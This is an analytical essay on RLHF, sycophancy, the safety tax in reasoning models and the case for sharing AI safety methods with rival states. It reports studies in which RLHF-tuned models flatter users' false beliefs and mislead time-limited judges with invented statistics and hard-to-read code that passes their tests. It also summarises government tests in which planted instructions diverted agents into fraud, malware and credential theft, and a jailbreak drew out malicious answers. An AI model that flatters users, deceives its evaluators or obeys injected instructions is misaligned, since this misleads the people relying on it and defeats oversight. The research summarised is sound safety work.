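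Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and the ratio of the two averages is 2. The odds of agreement double from 0.43 to 0.86, so the model now agrees 46 per cent of the time. If it had started at 1 per cent, the same reward would have raised the rate to only 2 per cent. A model that gives the correct answer a high probability, whatever the user believes, is therefore largely protected from this effect.

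Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version trained on demonstrations. These results support the theory's prediction about the direction of the change and show that the same method can make a model more truthful on one prompt and less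 truthful on another. Ren, Basart and colleagues also found sycophancy rising with capability in base models, so preference training is not its only source.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of β · log 2 would hold agreement at 30 per cent. They prove that such a penalty changes the result of RLHF as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they have not trained a model with it to check that it preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

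### Wrong answers that persuade people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

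The researchers paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and they didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, points | Judges' error rate, % | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
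| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, although a developer who measured only approval would have recorded all three as progress. With the first reward, the judges ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

The tuned question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed all the judge's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set. The original model's program failed the judge's first test, though it passed 58 per cent of the full set.

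The judges did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original's. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Both models were small and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer systems or careful experts. But an officer checking an AI system's advice in a crisis would also have little time. A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did little better than chance here, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

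### Did RLHF research speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers need to solve basic alignment problems before they can make progress on harder ones, and that more ambitious proposals build on RLHF methods. He also thinks RLHF did little to speed up AI, because training on demonstrations works nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He roughly estimates that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

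He adds that holding back a useful method might only postpone progress. People would underestimate AI for longer, then invest heavily once they found out what it could do, and progress would speed up when systems were already more dangerous.

Critics point to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022. One commenter argues that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the product led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replies that the underlying model had also improved, and that a free, convenient chat window showed the public how capable language models had already become. He thinks a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

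Contractors preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations in 73 per cent of comparisons. This is some evidence against the view that demonstrations alone work nearly as well as preference-based fine-tuning, at least as raters judge the results. But demonstrations alone gave a large improvement over GPT-3. Raters' preferences also don't measure how many customers a product would win or lose.

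Other comparisons are less informative. The critic describes Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as too badly behaved to be commercially viable, and cites it as an example of what happens without RLHF. This argument depends on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot. Commenters also compare two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, because only the second used reinforcement learning against a reward model, but their pre-training data may also have differed.

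Christiano and the critic were closer on the numbers than their arguments imply. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano found that figure plausible and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does, and might count for three to five times as much.

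The critic also argues that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answers that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that this applies to the benefits as well as the harms. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good.

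The experiments support the critics' premise that RLHF made language models more useful. They can't show how much later a similar product would have appeared without the safety researchers' work, and the estimates of that delay in weeks are informal guesses.

### Training with AI feedback

Some developers replace part of the human judgement with an AI model's. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against written principles, so people don't have to label which answers are harmful. According to *As AI Systems Become More Capable*, a repost of the Constitutional AI paper, the resulting assistant was less evasive than ones trained on human labels of harm, and crowdworkers preferred it.

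Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to try such methods, since an AI judge that follows explicit rules need not share the raters' preference for agreement. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant, but this doesn't confirm that the AI judge avoided that bias, because raters who like agreement would also favour a sycophantic model.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Researchers who study how safety training affects reasoning models usually call the alignment tax a safety tax. If J is a model's score on reasoning tasks, the definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) amounts to

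safety tax = max(0, J before safety training − J after)

A model whose score falls from 80 to 74 per cent has a tax of 6 points, and one whose score rises to 81 has none. The survey on trustworthiness in reasoning models describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its capability more. The survey's definition of the tax as an inevitable loss of general performance is too strong, since Bai and colleagues' larger models improved.

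Conversely, reasoning can make a model less safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on worked reasoning can severely reduce its safety. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), Qwen3 models became more accurate on unaltered logic questions as they reasoned longer, but their alignment got worse when the researchers altered the input. Triggering longer reasoning in standard models also made them less safe against every attack tested.

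A comparison across models appears to show the opposite. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks 32 models by their resistance to attack, and the three safest were all reasoning models. The researchers attribute this to the models' ability to reason and reflect. But two of the three came from OpenAI, so its safety training could also explain the result. The same study reports that post-training and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may weaken safety. Reasoning models can therefore be among the safest available even if training a given model to reason makes it less safe.

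Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training, and cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning harm the model's reasoning less. Developers often take safe example answers from a larger model, which may reason quite differently from the model they are training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instead steers the model being trained towards refusing harmful requests, and trains it on the safety reasoning it produces. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, this gave better safety than a standard reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning and much less training time.

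*SAVeR²* keeps reinforcement learning but replaces learned preferences with rewards that a program can verify. The model first learns to reason about safety from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it on several checks, using prompts selected for moderate difficulty so that it has room to improve. The aim is to make the model safer without reducing its general capability. If the method did this without raising capability either, it would be capability-neutral, unlike RLHF in the larger models that became more capable with it.

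## What studies of sharing with rivals add

Researchers who study cooperation between rival states generally advise states to share incident reports, rules and ways of checking claims before they share techniques that change a model. This advice comes from expert judgement and nuclear history, because no one has published measurements of what a rival gained from help with AI safety. Experiments on particular methods allow more specific advice, but they don't show whether armies would use more reliable weapons more often.

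### Four risks and four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperation. It could advance AI capability worldwide, advance the rival's capability relative to the other side's, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Cooperation can carry the first risk, making both states' systems more powerful, without the second, narrowing the gap between them. Suppose the two systems complete 60 and 40 per cent of a set of military tasks. A jointly developed method that adds 10 percentage points to both leaves the gap at 20 points. If the leader already uses the method and shares it, only the follower gains, and the gap shrinks to 10 points.

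Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks in four areas of research. They use "verification" to mean checking claims about a system or its hardware, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, infrastructure is shared software and computing power, and evaluation covers methods for testing models. The table summarizes their reasoning.

| Area | More capability worldwide | More capability for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chances to do harm |
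|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, unless a check reveals unknown properties | Avoidable if checks cover only claims both sides know | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Very low for established knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No access to systems, but states may skew the standards |
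| Infrastructure | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on shared systems | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power; backdoors |
| Evaluation | Unlikely directly, though a test can become a target | Possible through techniques that draw out a model's full ability | Possible for subjects such as cyberattack | Low for shared benchmarks, higher for joint testing |

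In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues rated verification and protocols as safer because work in these areas can mostly stay within what both sides already know. Their model for limiting what a check reveals is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Similarly, a check on a rival's missile-warning system could report only whether its false-alarm rate was below an agreed limit. Verification also includes mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, but Bucknall and colleagues considered such methods far too immature for language models and complex autonomous agents.

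Their ratings cover broad areas, and some work in the riskier areas is fairly safe. For example, general software for running tests need not reveal secrets, and testing the systems that monitor a model seems less risky to them than testing the model itself. They don't advise against cooperation on infrastructure or evaluation.

Training for robustness or calibration is not one of the four areas, so the ratings don't settle whether to share such methods. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that safety research could advance capability because the two are correlated. But a correlation across models doesn't show that a particular safety method raises capability, and temperature scaling is one that doesn't. Bucknall and colleagues also mention a different route, in which safety advances make a system more suitable for deployment. That can happen even if the method doesn't change capability.

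The current US-Chinese plans include work from both the safer and the riskier areas. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This is a protocol, and the main technical task is to agree on what counts as an incident and what information to pass on. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, so the United States could also learn from China here. The plans also include exchanging testing methods, which is a form of evaluation, and Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluation as harder. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two presidents' September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

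Revealing information is a risk for the side that does it and a benefit for its rival. Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) favour the talks partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn the same about the US.

### The nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues draw on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer*, to explain why the sharing was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the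 weapons.

Temperature scaling passes the simplicity test because an engineer can explain it with one formula, without revealing anything about the classifier. Adversarial training is also simple to describe, but demonstrating it on a real military system could reveal which attacks work against that system. Much of the value of preference-based fine-tuning lies in the comparisons, the reward model and the experience of the people who run the training, none of which can be conveyed by describing the basic design.

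RAND emphasises personal contact. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before the transfer, whereas a lack of earlier contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. RAND therefore recommends that American and Chinese AI experts start meeting before they have anything ambitious to share. Such contact can be fragile. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in an unofficial capacity in July 2026.

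Pakistan's case also shows the limits of judging a safety measure by whether it adds capability. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but US policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. That could have raised the overall risk even though each weapon was safer.

The comparison with AI is weaker where safety training changes the same weights that give a model its skill. A state can share a bomb's lock without sharing any of the design that makes the bomb explode. Temperature scaling is the closest equivalent, because it adjusts a classifier's scores after the classifier has produced them. RLHF is much less like a lock, because the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it better at following other instructions.

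### A metric, a test, a method or a model

"Sharing AI safety" can mean giving a rival a metric, a test procedure, a training method, or a trained model or dataset. The rival gains something very different from each, even when they concern the same property.

Sharing the formula for calibration error gives away almost nothing, because it contains no data and no technique for reducing the error. The choice of metric still matters, because engineers will try to improve the score. A rival that adopts the Brier score, for example, has a reason to improve accuracy as well as calibration. Metrics for dangerous abilities are riskier to share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such a metric could guide someone trying to build the ability.

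Sharing a test procedure also reveals the test items, the conditions and often instructions for getting a model's best performance. Those instructions can be valuable in themselves. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have the instruction built in. RAND gives the example of a test that measures how much a model can help with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train the model to carry out such attacks. A government can reduce this risk by describing the test and letting the rival write its own items.

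A training method changes the model, so researchers have to measure its effect on capability. The research behind a method can also have unintended uses. RAND gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network produces its outputs. Researchers pursue it mainly to check that systems are safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, and they are especially useful to Chinese developers because export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

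Sharing a trained model gives the rival the most. An army that received a vehicle classifier hardened against attack would also get all of the classifier's ordinary accuracy and weights it could train further. Safeguards built into the model would not restrict the army for long. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

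Datasets vary more in what they would give a rival. Ten thousand labelled photographs of vehicles in snow could help a rival choose a calibration temperature, test a classifier or train a better one, and the helper can't control how the rival uses them. Photographs of a few patterns that fool a classifier would be less useful for general training, but the rival would learn from them what the helper knows about attacks.

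### Three methods a government might share

#### Temperature scaling

Calibration has improved along with accuracy in recent AI agents, though the two were only weakly related in older chat models. A rival may therefore get some of the benefit of better calibration as its systems advance, but it can't rely on that. The method doesn't change the capability of any classifier that reports its top-ranked answer.

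A government could therefore share the formula, a metric and advice on how often to refit the temperature, but leave the rival to collect its own labelled photographs.

#### Adversarial training

Resistance to attack depends more on the developer than on capability, so a rival's systems won't necessarily become more resistant as they advance. Adversarial training usually reduces image classifiers' accuracy somewhat, but making a reward model more robust can lead to a better chatbot.

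With a classifier, the rival mainly gains resistance to painted patterns. Because the classifier resists a pattern regardless of who painted it, this protection works against the helper's forces as well as against terrorists. The choice of system therefore matters more than the choice of method. Helping to protect a missile-warning system makes more sense than helping to protect a classifier that selects targets.

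#### Preference-based fine-tuning

RLHF is the hardest of the three to justify sharing. Scores based on users' preferences rise with capability, and RLHF itself made larger models more useful. It can also damage calibration and make wrong answers more persuasive, which a helper would not want.

RAND adds that developers can use preference training to instil any values, whether freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A government that shares the method therefore can't control what the rival trains its models to prefer. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. The DeepSeek models may have learned these narratives from their pre-training text, so the finding doesn't show that preference training was responsible.

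The basic recipe for RLHF has been public for years. A government could still add high-quality comparisons, a reward model or practical help, and these are also the parts most likely to raise capability.

### Whether commanders would use the weapon more

A method that doesn't improve general capability may still make a weapon more usable, because commanders will field systems they trust. RAND warns that this could make China a stronger competitor, or lead to the deployment of slightly safer but still unreliable systems where a mistake could start a crisis.

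American military officials also connect reliability with use. DARPA (2021), the US military's research agency, described strong defences against attack as critical to "establishing trust in the technology and ensuring its eventual use". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien said that troops have to trust AI that assists human decisions for it to be effective. She warned that an adversary able to inject uncertainty into the process would leave the force "kind of dead in the water". If fear of deception is keeping a system out of service, a method that removes that fear could lead the military to use it.

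Whether this makes accidents more common depends on how much use grows:

expected failures = number of uses × failure rate

Suppose a rival's system interprets 1,000 radar alerts a year and gets 2 wrong. A shared method cuts the failure rate to a quarter, or 0.5 per 1,000. The rival should then expect 1.5 failures a year if it uses the system for 3,000 alerts, but 5 if it uses it for 10,000. Sharing reduces the number of failures only if use grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls, which here means less than fourfold.

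The risk is greatest when the help makes a system reliable enough for the rival to field. If the rival's commanders refuse any system that fails more than once in 1,000 alerts, the original system causes no failures because nobody uses it. The improved system meets the standard, and at 10,000 alerts a year it causes 5 failures a year. But if the rival has already fielded the system and won't expand its use, the same help removes three-quarters of the failures.

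The calculation also has to subtract the mistakes people would have made without the system. If officers misread one alert in 1,000, they would make 10 mistakes on those 10,000 alerts, and the improved system would halve that number. The objection is stronger when a more reliable system leads an army to do something new, such as letting drones choose targets without waiting for a person, because there are no earlier human mistakes to subtract.

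Some capability-neutral methods can make commanders use a system less. A commander who acts on any label with confidence above 90 per cent would act on every label from the classifier described earlier, which always gave 95 per cent confidence and was right 80 per cent of the time. Temperature scaling lowers that confidence to 80 per cent, so the commander has to ask for a second opinion. If some of the corrected confidences stayed above 90 per cent, the commander would have better reason to act on those labels. Calibration can therefore reduce use where trust was too high, but it can also increase use where trust was too low. A test that exposes failures in winter conditions should also make commanders more cautious, provided they believe the result.

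The usability objection is therefore a good reason to look at the rival's plans for a system, but not a general argument against sharing. It is strongest when a method would remove a known obstacle to fielding an offensive weapon, and weakest when the system is already in service and its failure would endanger both sides.

Almost no published military data test any of this. The experiments on calibration, resistance to attack and preference training used small photographs, exam questions, office tasks and conversations. The satellite images in the distribution-shift studies come closest, but the researchers measured only whether models labelled them correctly, not how people used the labels. Military testing is also hard to compare across programmes. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, a contractor on a Pentagon project to build common AI testing tools, describes the department's testing as "quite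 fragmented", with different programmes making their own tools.

Researchers could test this directly in a military exercise by giving two groups of officers the same classifier, one with its original confidences and the other with corrected confidences, and counting how often each group acted, checked and made mistakes. Repeating the exercise after adversarially training the classifier would show whether officers rely more on a system they know is harder to fool. But the results might not predict what a government would do with the system in a crisis.

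### What the US military has already published

Withholding a method protects little if the rival can download it, and even military-funded work can be public. DARPA's programme on deceptive attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), produced defences and tests. Its manager, Bruce Draper, said in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems* that all GARD research was open source and available to everyone.

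DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's public page, lists four main resources:

- Armory, a testbed in which researchers run their defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library for attacking and defending models. It began outside the programme, and GARD researchers extended it.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool systems for detecting objects in images.
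- A self-study collection from Google Research of defences that are known to be broken, so that people can learn how to find the faults.

Together, these cover test procedures, training methods and a dataset. The patches in APRICOT resemble paint on a tank more than the tiny pixel changes in the standard CIFAR-10 test do. The list includes no trained military model and no images from a weapon in service.

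Later work made the tools easier to use and better suited to military needs. The *Armory-library* project page describes a package of GARD's testing techniques for general users, who can install it with a single command. IBM also worked with the Pentagon to extend ART for uses such as drones and surveillance. That extension is open source too, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2022 that a related programme would focus more specifically on the military, so the open releases may not include everything that American forces know.

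DARPA had reasons to accept that rivals would benefit. Draper compared the field to cryptography, where inviting outsiders to attack a system has made the technology stronger. He also argued that countries buy software from one another, so secure American software has limited use if it has to work with insecure software from elsewhere. His main worry was an attack on civilian systems, such as one that made self-driving cars crash across a city. These arguments support openness in general, but they don't show that making a rival's weapons harder to deceive is harmless.

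A government that shares the published methods for adversarial training and standard robustness tests therefore adds little to what the rival already has. It could add more by explaining how to use the tools well. Draper said the programme published tutorials because people also need background knowledge. DARPA had found that developers often believed a defence worked broadly when a slightly different attack would defeat it.

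The argument is weaker for unpublished methods. RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets sooner or later, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. Recent measurements give an idea of what a few months are worth. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were about

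10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times as high on a given task. A method that removed part of that gap would be valuable even if the rival would have found it within the year. But the figure measures the combined effect of everything that separates the two models, and no safety method is likely to account for much of it.

### Capable models with weak safeguards

The case for helping a rival depends largely on its safeguards lagging behind its capabilities. An evaluation in September 2025 by CAISI, a US government body, suggests that DeepSeek's may. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every capability benchmark. The gaps were largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

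The gaps in security were much wider. CAISI planted malicious instructions to divert agents from their users' tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the leading American models. Diverted agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

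The DeepSeek models were behind on both safeguards and capability, so this result does not cleanly separate the two. The tester, CAISI, also had a stake in the outcome, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI itself said that the measurements had known methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Even without a comparison, a 94 per cent response rate is poor for any model that people use as an agent.

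A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, is better evidence that safeguards can vary at similar levels of capability. The Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026. In CAISI's tests, it scored close to DeepSeek V4 Pro on most benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions (91.4 per cent against DeepSeek's 90.4) and a private software test (41.7 per cent against 43.8). CAISI nevertheless judged that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against it. When an automated system developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

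Part of the remaining gap may come from how CAISI ran the tests. It used the American models through their developers' cloud services, with any additional safeguards switched on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. Z.ai published no results on resistance to hijacking, so it isn't clear what the company did to improve it. But Z.ai's progress suggests that a Chinese developer can build better safeguards than DeepSeek had in 2025 without a formal American programme of help.

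Safeguards against misuse and safeguards against hijacking matter differently to an outside government. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on a web browser. More refusals would make the public model safer but would not restrain the Chinese military, which could remove them from its own copy. The military would want to keep resistance to hijacking, which would also benefit other countries.
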